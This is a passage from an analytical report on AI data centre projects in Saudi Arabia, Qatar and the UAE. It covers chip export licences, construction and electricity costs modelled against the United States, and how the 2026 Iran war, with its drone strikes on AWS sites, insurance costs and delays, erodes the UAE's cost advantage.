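- **A 6-gigawatt campus.** Humain has chosen a contractor for the site's basic infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The contractor is joining under an "early contractor involvement" arrangement, which usually means that it helps with the design before the two sides settle the full price.

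In November 2025, Elon Musk announced that Humain would develop another 500 megawatts of data centre capacity for his company xAI, using Nvidia chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the data centre would hold about 250,000 chips, seven times the number in Humain's known approval. Being on the UAE list does not help xAI in Saudi Arabia. Latitude Media listed the project as under construction in spring 2026, but no one has announced that chips have arrived or that a licence on that scale has been granted.

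Humain's borrowing is better evidence of what it expects to build soon. In November 2026, it signed two loans with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that need about 25 megawatts. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for substations, power lines and grid connections that could support one gigawatt, so Humain is preparing for 40 times the capacity those chips need.

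Nexithon Technologies concludes that grid connections are the scarcer resource. The order of the work is consistent with that, but a developer with firm customers for only 25 megawatts would also finance the grid first, because substations take a long time to build and don't lose value each time Nvidia releases a new chip.

### Qai's plans in Qatar

Qatar has a large chip allowance but very little data centre capacity to house the chips. Its national AI company, Qai, is installing its first chips in an existing data centre owned by the Qatari company MEEZA, according to Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026). Qai avoids waiting for a new building, but the existing one limits which chips it can install. Qai's chief operating officer said it was using "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure". The newest racks need liquid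 cooling and far more power per square metre than an ordinary cloud data centre provides.

The agreement with MEEZA came seven weeks before Washington announced the 300,000-chip deal, so the deal did not cause the agreement. *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), an article by iFynx, a software company with clients in the Gulf, found no confirmed sale under the new allowance by early December.

Qai has also had a $20 billion infrastructure partnership with the Canadian investor Brookfield since December 2025. Some of its construction will be abroad, including a project next to the Drax power station in England that, according to iFynx, Qai hopes to open in early 2028. Neither the partnership's value nor the English project shows how much capacity Qatar itself will have.

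At the end of 2024, the Gulf had around one gigawatt of data centre capacity installed or under construction, mostly for ordinary cloud computing, and Qatar had about 10% of it (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). Using the full allowance would take at least 600 megawatts, about six times what Qatar had built or started by then.

### Announced, permitted, delivered and operating

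The table shows each project's status in early December 2026. Megawatts in brackets assume 2 kilowatts per chip.

| Project | Announced | Permitted | Chips delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | No ceiling for approved buyers | First UAE batch in May 2026; number and site unknown | None known; 200 MW in commissioning |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4 GW | No ceiling for approved buyers | None known | None |
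| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | No ceiling for approved buyers | None known | None known; handover in preparation |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion | No ceiling | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025; later total unknown | At least some of these |
| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, and an earlier plan for 600,000 chips (1.2 GW) | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s (70 MW) | Some, from December 2025 | Some; size unknown |
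| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Unknown | Some | Some; size unknown |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | No separate licence known | None known | None; first 100 MW expected in 2028 |
| Humain, Al-Saad | 100 MW, possibly 200 MW | No separate licence known | None known | None; seeking a builder in October |
| Humain, new campus | 6 GW | No separate licence known | None known | None; early planning |
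| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | No separate licence known | None known | None known |
| Qai in Qatar | $20 billion partnership, partly for projects abroad | 100,000 chips (200 MW) | No confirmed sale under the deal | First deployment under way; size unknown |
| American operators in Qatar | No project known | 200,000 chips (400 MW) | None known | None known |

The Saudi rows should not be added together, because Humain's deals with Nvidia and AMD are for equipment, some of which will presumably go into the sites listed separately.

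### Who would use the chips

Just Security infers that demand in the Gulf is weakening because Humain's executives gave few details of their building plans on a Saudi podcast in May 2026, and because most new deals in the region apply existing AI rather than train new models. For example, G42 is working on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander. This evidence is fairly weak, since a vague interview is a poor guide to Humain's orders, and a bank that uses AI every day also needs chips, though perhaps not the newest ones.

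Many of the large known customers are foreign. Humain plans 84 megawatts with Nvidia, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for its campus at Neom, the development that includes Oxagon, is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). DataVolt also wants to export computing power from Neom, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026).

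The UAE has similar hopes. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Almost half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, according to Middle East AI News, so a data centre there could answer many people's requests with little delay. At home, the UAE's minister for AI has described a measured expansion rather than building "blindly" before demand exists.

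Local customers seem very unlikely to fill a 5-gigawatt campus in the next few years, because the Gulf had only about a gigawatt of data centres of all kinds two years ago. There is some local demand, though. Saudi government services reportedly run on Humain's chips, and Qai intends to serve companies that want to keep their data in Qatar.

Foreign customers can rent chips in many places, so they are a less secure basis for a large data centre. They will come to the Gulf only if it is cheaper, faster to build in or closer to their own users. The November 2026 control on serving Chinese companies also mostly rules out one large group of potential customers. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is seeking billions from outside investors and preparing to sell shares to the public, but that it might struggle to secure customers and to get its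 projects in the right order.

### What limits each country now

In the UAE, companies outside the approved list still need licences, but licences no longer limit the approved buyers. For the next few months, the limit is how quickly Khazna can commission its buildings and how quickly the users of those buildings can obtain and install perhaps 150,000 chips. After that, the limit will be the pace of construction, which the war may slow further.

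Saudi Arabia seems short of finished, powered buildings today, but licences could become the limit again in 2027. Humain's approval covers computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, and its order for 27,000 Nvidia chips could exceed that if it includes enough of the faster Rubin chips. If half were Rubins and each counted as two GB300s, the order would count as 40,500. Humain has also received some chips already. For the xAI data centre and the later phases at Oxagon, it would certainly need much larger licences, along with customers willing to commit before construction.

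Qatar lacks the buildings and power to use more chips, so a larger chip allowance would add nothing in the near future. Construction takes around two years, so projects that have not started by the end of 2026 will have little time to use the allowance before it ends. Qatar will probably leave much of it unused unless Washington extends the deadline.

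## Costs and building times in the Gulf and the United States

Microsoft can now send Nvidia's best chips to its data centres in the UAE without a licence, just as it can send them to Texas. Its choice between the two depends largely on which site would earn more. According to the most detailed public estimate, which leaves out the effects of the war with Iran, a new data centre would earn slightly more in the UAE than in the United States. A six-month wait for an export licence could erase that difference.

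### How to value a data centre

A data centre costs billions of dollars before it earns anything, and its income falls as its chips age. To compare two sites, a developer has to put money from different years on the same scale. *Life-cycle value* does this by counting later money as worth less:

Life-cycle value = Σ (Rₜ − Oₜ − Tₜ − Kₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ + S ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

The sum runs over every year t, from the start of the project to its last year of operation, n. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, apply this method to a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia GB200 chips. Their model, which they built at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, covers twelve years of operation in ten countries. The UAE is the only Gulf state among them. The terms of the formula are:

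- R, revenue: the number of chips, times the hours in the year, the share of those hours when customers use them, and the hourly price. The model starts with 70% use and $10 an hour, which brings in nearly $200 million a month once the centre is full. That implies about 39,000 chips.
- O, operating costs: electricity, maintenance and staff.
- T, taxes: each country's tax rate, its rules for deducting the cost of equipment, and any local incentives.
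- K, capital spending: the building, its power and cooling systems, and the chips and servers. The model replaces the chips every four years, so the owner pays for three generations of them.
- r, the discount rate: the yearly return that investors require. The model uses 6% above inflation, roughly what capital costs a big technology company. At that rate, a dollar that arrives in one year counts as 94 cents today, and a dollar that arrives in twelve years counts as 50 cents.
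- S, terminal value: what the centre is still worth after twelve years. The model takes eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

The total for the United States is about $10 billion. Revenue is the least certain part of this estimate. The lowest published hourly rental price for a GB200 was $10.50 in May 2026, but large customers with long contracts pay less, and nobody knows how fast prices will fall. By the time the owner replaces the chips, monthly revenue could be in the tens of millions of dollars. An error in chip prices would affect every country similarly, so the comparison between countries is more reliable than the $10 billion total.

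### What changes the value most

Phillips-Robins and colleagues changed one assumption at a time for the American data centre and recorded how much value it lost.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
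| Cost of on-site gas turbines doubles | $168 million |
| Owner can no longer deduct equipment costs at once | $61 million |
| Extra cooling, compared with a cool country such as Finland | $60 million |

The delay costs about 5.5% of the centre's value, which the paper rounds to $550 million. It is the largest item in the table, though electricity is nearly as large.

Electricity prices have a small effect in the model because electricity costs little compared with a data centre's revenue. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt site running at full power all year would pay about $66 million, less than 3% of its first full year's revenue of nearly $2.4 billion. Halving the price increase in the model halves the loss, so the effect is proportional. On that basis, a government that gave the centre free electricity for its whole life would add about $441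 million to its value, less than the centre would gain from opening a year earlier.

Land, labour and building materials also have a limited effect on the total capital cost, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70% to 80% of it and sell for similar prices everywhere. Developers in a country where construction is 10% cheaper therefore save only 2% to 3% of their total capital spending.

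### Why a lost year costs less than a year's revenue

A year's delay postpones nearly $2.4 billion of revenue, but the modelled loss is less than a quarter of that because the owner still gets twelve years of income from the centre and also pays for the chips later.

Suppose a centre is worth $10 billion if it opens on time, and every cost and every payment then slips by exactly one year. Its value today becomes:

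$10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion

The loss is $566 million, within 5% of the model's own figure. The same calculation works for other delays:

| Delay | Loss in the Carnegie model | Loss from discounting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | $145 million |
| 6 months | $353 million | $287 million |
| 1 year | $543 million | $566 million |
| 18 months | $877 million | $837 million |

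The model's figures rise unevenly because it discounts by whole years. If one more month of delay moves the chip purchase into the next year, billions of dollars of spending are discounted by an extra year, and the centre's value goes up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this as an artefact. For delays of a few months, the smoother figures in the last column are probably the better guide.

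The loss also depends on what the owner has already paid for. If a $920 million building is finished and only the chips are late, the owner can't postpone the cost of the building, and a year's delay costs about $620 million. The loss is far larger if the chips have arrived but the site has no power. Chips that sit in a warehouse for a year lose a quarter of their four-year life, including the months when they could have earned the most, so the owner could lose most of the $2.4 billion for good. Developers usually avoid this by taking delivery of chips at the end of construction.

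Companies that pay more for capital lose more from delays. At a discount rate of 10%, a one-year delay reduces a data centre's value by 9%. Delays therefore matter more for Humain, which is borrowing and looking for outside investors, than for Microsoft, which can fund construction from its profits.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what an export licence is worth. The UAE's advantage in the model is 3.5%, or about $350 million on a $10 billion centre. A six-month delay costs between $287 million and $353 million, which would cancel most or all of that advantage. G42 waited about six months for its first approval, and about another six for its first chips. For approved buyers with a building ready, the July 2026 rule could be worth as much as all the UAE's other advantages combined. A six-month wait might cost nothing if the buyer's building is still unfinished.

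### Twenty-two months against twenty-four

*Time to power* is the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. It excludes the site search and early planning, which companies rarely disclose. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a time to power of 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, not counting any delay from the war. For every country, they allow another twelve months after that to fill the centre.

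The American estimate comes mainly from Epoch AI's records of large data centres. Of 23 American projects, 20 had a known start date. Those with their own power plants took 13 months on average to start running, and those that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months, because queues for grid connections are growing and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. The midpoint of the two raised figures is 24 months.

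Without that adjustment, the American average would have been 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's. The adjustment seems sensible, but it means that the UAE's lead in building time depends on a judgement about future American queues. Some American projects have been faster than either estimate. The first phase of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had power after 13 months, and Amazon had nearly 500 megawatts running for Anthropic in Indiana within 18 months.

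The 22-month estimate for the UAE is less well supported because it comes largely from Epoch AI's forecast for a single unfinished project, Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate to low confidence in their estimates outside the United States. Still, the project's progress so far is consistent with the estimate. It was announced in May 2025, so 22 months would end in March 2027, and Khazna began commissioning the first two buildings in December 2026. If chips are running there by March, the estimate will have been right despite a war in the region.

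Other Gulf projects have been slower, including Khazna's data centre in Ajman. *Data Centres* (2025), a briefing on the Middle East by the law firm DLA Piper, lists delays, budget overruns, design changes and worker shortages as common problems in the region.

The best reason to expect faster building in the UAE is the state's control over electricity. Officials can tell state-owned utilities to put an AI project first. In the United States, a developer may need agreement from several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and a local council. In MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities*, Karen Young, an energy researcher at Columbia University, argues that power plants are easier to permit and build in the UAE because of its "concentration of funding and decision-making".

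Dubai's utility connects commercial projects of up to 150 kilowatts within five days, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. A 100-megawatt data centre needs nearly 700 times as much power and usually requires its own substation, so this popular example of the Gulf's speed is misleading.

Government control also can't fix equipment shortages. Buyers in North America wait more than two years for large transformers, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028. Gulf developers buy from many of the same companies, so they may face similar waits unless they ordered early.

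### Where the UAE's 3.5% comes from

Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the UAE's $350 million lead largely to speed, but speed seems to explain only about a third of it, judging by their own figures for delay. Opening two months earlier is worth about $100 million by simple discounting, or $120 million if scaled down from the model's result for three months. The UAE would have to be about seven months faster for speed alone to explain the full lead. The model discounts by whole years, which might account for some of the difference if the two months move a large payment from one year into another.

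Cheaper construction explains another part. The model adjusts building costs with an index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend. In the index's 2025 edition, a data centre cost $9.2 per watt to build in the UAE and $11.3 in Saudi Arabia, according to Gulf Construction's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over supply chain*. In the United States, it cost $9.5 in Charlotte, $9.8 in Phoenix and Columbus, $12.9 in New Jersey and $13.3 in Silicon Valley, according to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends*. These prices don't include chips.

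Building a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE instead of Phoenix saves about $60 million. The saving over Silicon Valley is $410 million, but few companies would build a large AI data centre in Silicon Valley. The choice of American city can therefore matter more than the choice between the UAE and the United States. The same data centre would cost $150 million more to build in Saudi Arabia than in Phoenix.

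The index covers ordinary air-cooled data centres. Turner & Townsend found that liquid-cooled buildings for AI cost 7% to 10% more than air-cooled ones in the United States, but it didn't have enough data for a worldwide comparison.

Speed and construction together explain roughly $170 million of the $350 million. The rest must come from taxes and running costs. Taxes are the most likely source, because the UAE taxes corporate profits at a lower rate and AI data centres in the model are very profitable. An American owner might keep only part of that benefit, since the United States also taxes some of its companies' foreign profits.

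The gap in construction costs has probably widened since. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) reported in November that American costs had risen by 13%, citing research by Turner & Townsend. CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026) reports that the Middle East averages $9.93 per watt in the firm's latest index, less than Europe, Asia and North America. If costs rose by 13% in Phoenix and 5% in the UAE, the saving on a 100-megawatt building would grow from $60 million to about $140 million, which is still less than half the cost of a six-month delay.

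### A second comparison finds no advantage

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, also compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE and the United States. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* estimates that the total is similar in both countries. Construction is more expensive and permits take longer in the United States, but it has cheaper energy, a milder environment and a large industry with experience building data centres.

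GovAI concludes that if these estimates are roughly right, lower costs don't explain why American cloud companies are interested in the UAE. It suggests other motives, such as subsidies, an expectation that costs there will fall, other business that an investment might bring, and protection against delays in the United States.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. GovAI adds up costs, while the Carnegie model also counts revenue and when it arrives. A faster grid connection is one of the UAE's main attractions, but GovAI left out grid connection times for large data centres, partly because it had too little data. Without its two-month lead, the UAE's advantage in the Carnegie model would shrink to about 2.4%, which neither study's data are good enough to distinguish from zero. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves cite GovAI's work as agreeing that the UAE has no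 substantial cost advantage.

GovAI had no 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE to draw on, because nobody had built one yet. The country's 35 data centres had a combined capacity of 358 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM, or about 10 megawatts each. Saudi Arabia's 58 averaged 5 megawatts in 2024. Khazna has since finished buildings as large as the one GovAI modelled, and their actual costs, if Khazna published them, would be more useful than either model.

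### Electricity and heat

GovAI found that energy is cheaper in the United States than in the Gulf, which is surprising because the Gulf is famous for cheap energy. One likely explanation is the Gulf's heat.

A data centre's electricity bill depends on the price of power and on how much the site uses for cooling. Engineers measure this overhead with *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that for every kilowatt the computers use, the site needs another half kilowatt, mostly for cooling. Multiplying the electricity price by the PUE gives the cost of each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

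The Carnegie model uses a PUE of 1.15 for the United States. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, gives 1.5 as the average for data centres in Saudi Arabia and 1.1 as typical for AI data centres in cool climates. It puts the Saudi electricity tariff for cloud computing at 4.8 cents. *Datacenters in the Desert* (2025) uses an electricity price of 7.7 cents for the UAE, against 10.9 cents in Texas.

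| Site | Price per kWh | PUE | Cost per kWh of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Carnegie price | 7.5 cents | 1.15 | 8.6 cents |
| Texas, higher price | 10.9 cents | 1.15 | 12.5 cents |
| UAE, efficient new building | 7.7 cents | 1.2 | 9.2 cents |
| UAE, with the Saudi average PUE | 7.7 cents | 1.5 | 11.6 cents |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.8 cents | 1.5 | 7.2 cents |

At the Carnegie price, energy is cheaper in the UAE only if the PUE there is below 1.12, which would be very hard to achieve in a country where temperatures reach 50°C. At the higher Texas price, it is cheaper at any PUE below 1.63. Whether the UAE has cheaper energy therefore depends mostly on the price one assumes American data centres pay. Large buyers can usually negotiate lower prices than ordinary businesses, so Carnegie's 7.5 cents seems more realistic for a hyperscaler, and it supports GovAI's conclusion.

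For a 100-megawatt site, the difference between the first and fourth rows of the table is only about $22 million a year, or 1% of the site's early revenue.

Heat also reduces the number of chips a site can run when its grid connection limits its size. A 100-megawatt connection leaves 87 megawatts for computing equipment at a PUE of 1.15 but only 67 megawatts at a PUE of 1.5, enough for 23% fewer chips. New buildings should have a PUE below 1.5, because the Saudi average includes many older data centres with air cooling. Liquid cooling, which the newest Nvidia racks need anyway, removes heat much more efficiently than air.

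Saudi Arabia's low electricity tariff is an advantage, but perhaps not a decisive one. Compared with Carnegie's figure for the US electricity price, it would save a 100-megawatt centre about $90 million over twelve years, after discounting. That is less than the extra $150 million it costs to build in Saudi Arabia instead of Phoenix. With the higher Texas price, which is also plausible, the saving would be about $340 million, more than the extra building cost.

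Alshehri and colleagues found that the cost of computing depends far more on how busy the chips are than on the price of electricity. In their model, a fixed amount of computing costs more than $3.40 when a data centre runs at about a tenth of its capacity, but around 50 cents when it is steadily busy. Doubling the electricity price raises the cost by about a tenth. A Saudi developer would gain more from signing one large customer before opening than from any likely cut in its electricity price.

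### Water

Many data centres evaporate water for cooling, which saves electricity but is a problem in a desert. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 chips with evaporative cooling in the UAE would use 34.3 million litres a year. The study assumes a PUE of 1.8, higher than a well-designed new building should have. At the same rate of water use per unit of electricity, a 100-megawatt site would need roughly 1.5 billion litres a year.

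The water itself would cost little. *Compute at Scale* (2023) uses an American price of a quarter of a cent per litre. At that price, 1.5 billion litres would cost less than $4 million a year. Even if the price were five times higher, the bill would be less than 1% of the centre's early revenue.

Getting the water is harder. The UAE has some of the world's scarcest natural water supplies and gets 42% of its drinking water from desalination plants, which use a lot of energy. A large campus might have to pay for new desalination plants and pipes, or for a cooling system that hardly uses water. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a system of this kind that circulates the same liquid past the chips in a closed loop. Such systems usually need more electricity on hot days, which raises PUE.

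*Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a worldwide model of data centre costs, also includes the water that power plants use. It estimates that water constraints raise construction costs in West Asia by up to $1.50 per watt, or $150 million for 100 megawatts. That would be more than the saving from cheaper construction in the UAE. But the model also raises US costs by up to $1.63 per watt for land, which roughly offsets the water cost. That land estimate looks high, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that land for a 100-megawatt centre costs about $61 million, compared with up to $163 million in the model.

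### Subsidies, customers and delays at home

Since the underlying costs are so close, a Gulf government could make its country the cheaper location with a moderate subsidy. The UAE already charges no value-added tax on most data centre activity, according to EnterpriseAM. State-owned companies can also offer cheap land, build substations at their own expense or accept a low return on a shared project. Governments rarely publish such terms, so neither study can measure how much the UAE pays to attract American companies.

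State investors in the Gulf may also care less about returns than private developers do. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* observes that their spending often follows priorities set by national leaders and is less sensitive to price. This can explain why Abu Dhabi builds data centres, but an American company that pays for its own chips still has to find customers for them.

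Those customers could easily matter more than the location. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%, because most of its costs stay the same. An American site would therefore need only about 2% more revenue than a site in the UAE to match its value. The model assumes that a chip earns the same revenue in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against Amazon's and Google's prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips, prices in most countries were within 10% of each other. A difference much smaller than 10% would be enough to change which country ranks first.

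The strongest commercial reason to build in the Gulf may be a shortage of sites in the United States. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in the main American data centre markets was vacant in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Local approvals had also become an obstacle to building more, alongside power and fibre connections. A company may therefore have to choose between building in Abu Dhabi now and building in Texas a year later. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay in Texas would increase the UAE's advantage from 3.5% to more than 9%, as long as the war doesn't delay the Abu Dhabi project too.

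## How the Iran war changes the case for building in the Gulf

The estimates that put the UAE slightly ahead of the United States assume peace in the Gulf. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and within days Iranian drones hit American data centres in the region. Under fairly mild assumptions, the war lowers the value of a new 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE by about $520 million, which is more than the UAE's whole peacetime advantage.

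### The attacks and the outages

On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Latitude Media describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment. The attack damaged only three of the Gulf's 233 data centres, but banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the region went offline.

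*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second group of AWS sites in Bahrain failed in April, which took the company's whole Bahrain region offline. By the end of that month, AWS had stopped billing customers in Bahrain and the UAE. In September it announced that it could not recover any data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months.

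Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, in an April video that included a map of the site. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites two people who confirmed that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked. There are no known strikes on the campus.

A ceasefire in June lasted only a few weeks, and President Trump declared it over on 10 July (Elimam, Abouhassira and Mills, 2026, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*). On the same day, BIS announced that approved buyers in the UAE could import AI chips without a licence. Later in July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain (TechSpot, 2026, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Just Security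 also reports that missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again that month, but the claim that the hub was destroyed comes from Iran.

By August the two sides had reached another truce, again without a lasting agreement (Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*, 2026). By mid-November an American naval blockade and Iran's hard line had frozen the talks (Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate*, 2026). On 3 December the US military said the blockade had redirected 163 ships, while Iran claimed that tankers were hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz (CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*). The United States was relying on the blockade instead of air strikes, but there was still no peace deal.

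### Materials, staff and stronger buildings

The war has disrupted shipping, which can delay even data centres far from any missile strike. It has disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Fujairah lies outside the Strait of Hormuz, so it would otherwise be the obvious port for cargo avoiding the strait. DW reports that blockades of the strait, first by Iran and then by the United States, delayed hardware deliveries. Chips are light and valuable enough to fly in, but transformers, cooling equipment and steel mostly come by sea. At the UAE's 2025 price of $9.2 per watt, a 10% rise in building costs adds $92 million to a 100-megawatt site.

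The war also makes data centres harder to staff. Nvidia temporarily closed its Dubai office in the first days of the war and told employees to work remotely, according to TrendForce's *Middle East Escalation Hits Tech* (2026), but engineers who install transformers have to be on site. Some developers have relaxed their rules on working in person, and salaries may have to include hazard pay. The UAE is especially exposed because it recruits so many of its specialists abroad, and they can leave for jobs elsewhere. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the country's AI talent studied there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States.

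Making buildings harder to destroy also adds to the cost. Emirati planners are considering blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and underground halls, according to Reuters. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. Their redesign of the campus also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Nobody has published a price for any of this, and it's unclear how much the state would pay and how much tenants would pay through their rent.

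Planners will also probably split the later phases of the campus among several sites. One attack would then destroy less, but each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and defences. Dispersal suits answering users' requests more than training the largest models, because training works best when many thousands of chips are close together.

### War insurance

Many commercial insurance policies exclude damage from armed conflict, so owners who want that protection have to buy separate war cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover.

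If $5 million buys a year's cover, the price corresponds to a one in twenty chance of total loss each year, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. That looks high compared with the March strikes, which affected 1.3% of the Gulf's data centres and did not cause a total loss at every site. But all three sites were Amazon's, and insurers would consider an American-backed campus beside an air base riskier than average.

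Insurance can matter more than the construction costs because the owner pays it every year and most of it covers the chips. A $920 million building makes up 20% to 30% of a data centre's capital cost, so the whole centre costs very roughly $4 billion. A 5% premium would be $200 million a year. Over twelve years of operation, discounted at 6%, that comes to about $1.5 billion, or 15% of the centre's value. Even with no delay, a lasting premium of about 1.2% would cancel the UAE's peacetime lead of $350 million.

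Wartime prices rarely last for twelve years. A state-backed owner such as G42 might also go without insurance and rely on Abu Dhabi to cover any losses. That would keep the cost out of the company's accounts, but the Emirati government would still bear the risk.

### Customers who need the service to stay up

AWS divides each of its regions into *availability zones*, separate sites that are meant to fail independently. An application spread across two zones can keep running through a fire or a power cut in one of them. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* explains that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Customers who want protection against this kind of event need copies outside the region. Most of AWS's customers had restored their systems elsewhere before the company gave up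 on recovering the data.

A bank can cheaply keep a copy of its records abroad. An AI company can copy its model cheaply too, but it also needs somewhere to run it, and 100 megawatts of spare chips costs billions. Instead, the company would probably rent capacity in two places, send its less urgent work to the Gulf and ask for a discount there. In the Carnegie model, a 5% discount would reduce the data centre's value by around $850 million.

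An actual outage would be worse. If the data centre in the model went offline for nine months soon after filling up, it would lose about $1.8 billion in revenue, and some customers might never come back. DW reports that people are also worried about the safety of the undersea cables that data centres need to serve foreign users.

Some executives expect the war to increase demand for AI in the Gulf. Marc Domenech, Nvidia's regional vice president, argued that governments and companies had understood the importance of having their own systems (The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026)). This is plausible for ministries and local banks, which saw what happens when a foreign company's cloud goes down. But the largest sites also need foreign customers, and a customer in India or Europe who only wants cheap computing can rent chips in a country that is not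 under attack.

### Carnegie's two war scenarios

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also calculated two scenarios with the war included, which turn the UAE's 3.5% lead into a deficit.

| | Limited damage | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
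| UAE compared with the United States | 1.7% below | 7.8% below |
| Change from the peacetime lead | 5.2 points | 11.3 points |
| Change in dollars, on a $10 billion data centre | $520 million | $1.13 billion |

In the first scenario the UAE goes from $350 million above the American data centre to $170 million below it. The figures given earlier for each cost produce a similar total:

- The six-month delay costs between $287 million and $353 million.
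- The extra construction cost is about $92 million.
- Insurance at 0.5% costs about $150 million over the centre's life.

The total is between $530 million and $595 million, close to the model's $520 million. Delay accounts for more than half of it. In the prolonged-war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth place among the ten countries in the model.

The war therefore undoes much of what the relaxed export controls achieved. The July rule removed a wait of about six months for an approved buyer with a finished building, but the first scenario adds six months of construction. Licence-free access may be worth very little while the war delays construction.

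Both scenarios probably understate the damage if the conflict continues. They assume insurance premiums of a tenth and a fifth of the quoted wartime price. They also assume that nervous customers don't reduce revenue and that investors demand no higher return than before. Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, has acknowledged that the Gulf now carries a "risk premium", according to Latitude Media. If that risk raised the return investors require from 6% to 8%, a dollar earned twelve years from now would be worth 40 cents today instead of 50.

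The scenarios could also be too pessimistic for a particular project. Khazna's first two buildings in Abu Dhabi could still meet the peacetime estimate, but Khazna had done about eight months of work on them before the war, so they are a weaker guide to projects that start now. For new projects, the second scenario looks more realistic than it did when Phillips-Robins and colleagues published it in June, because nine months of war have brought two truces but no settlement.

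### Who kept building and who held back

Most of the public statements are confident. In October, Nvidia said its AI plans for the Middle East "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). A speaker at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment (Combs, 2026, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Early in the war, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told CNN he was as "bullish" as he had ever been about long-term investment in the region.

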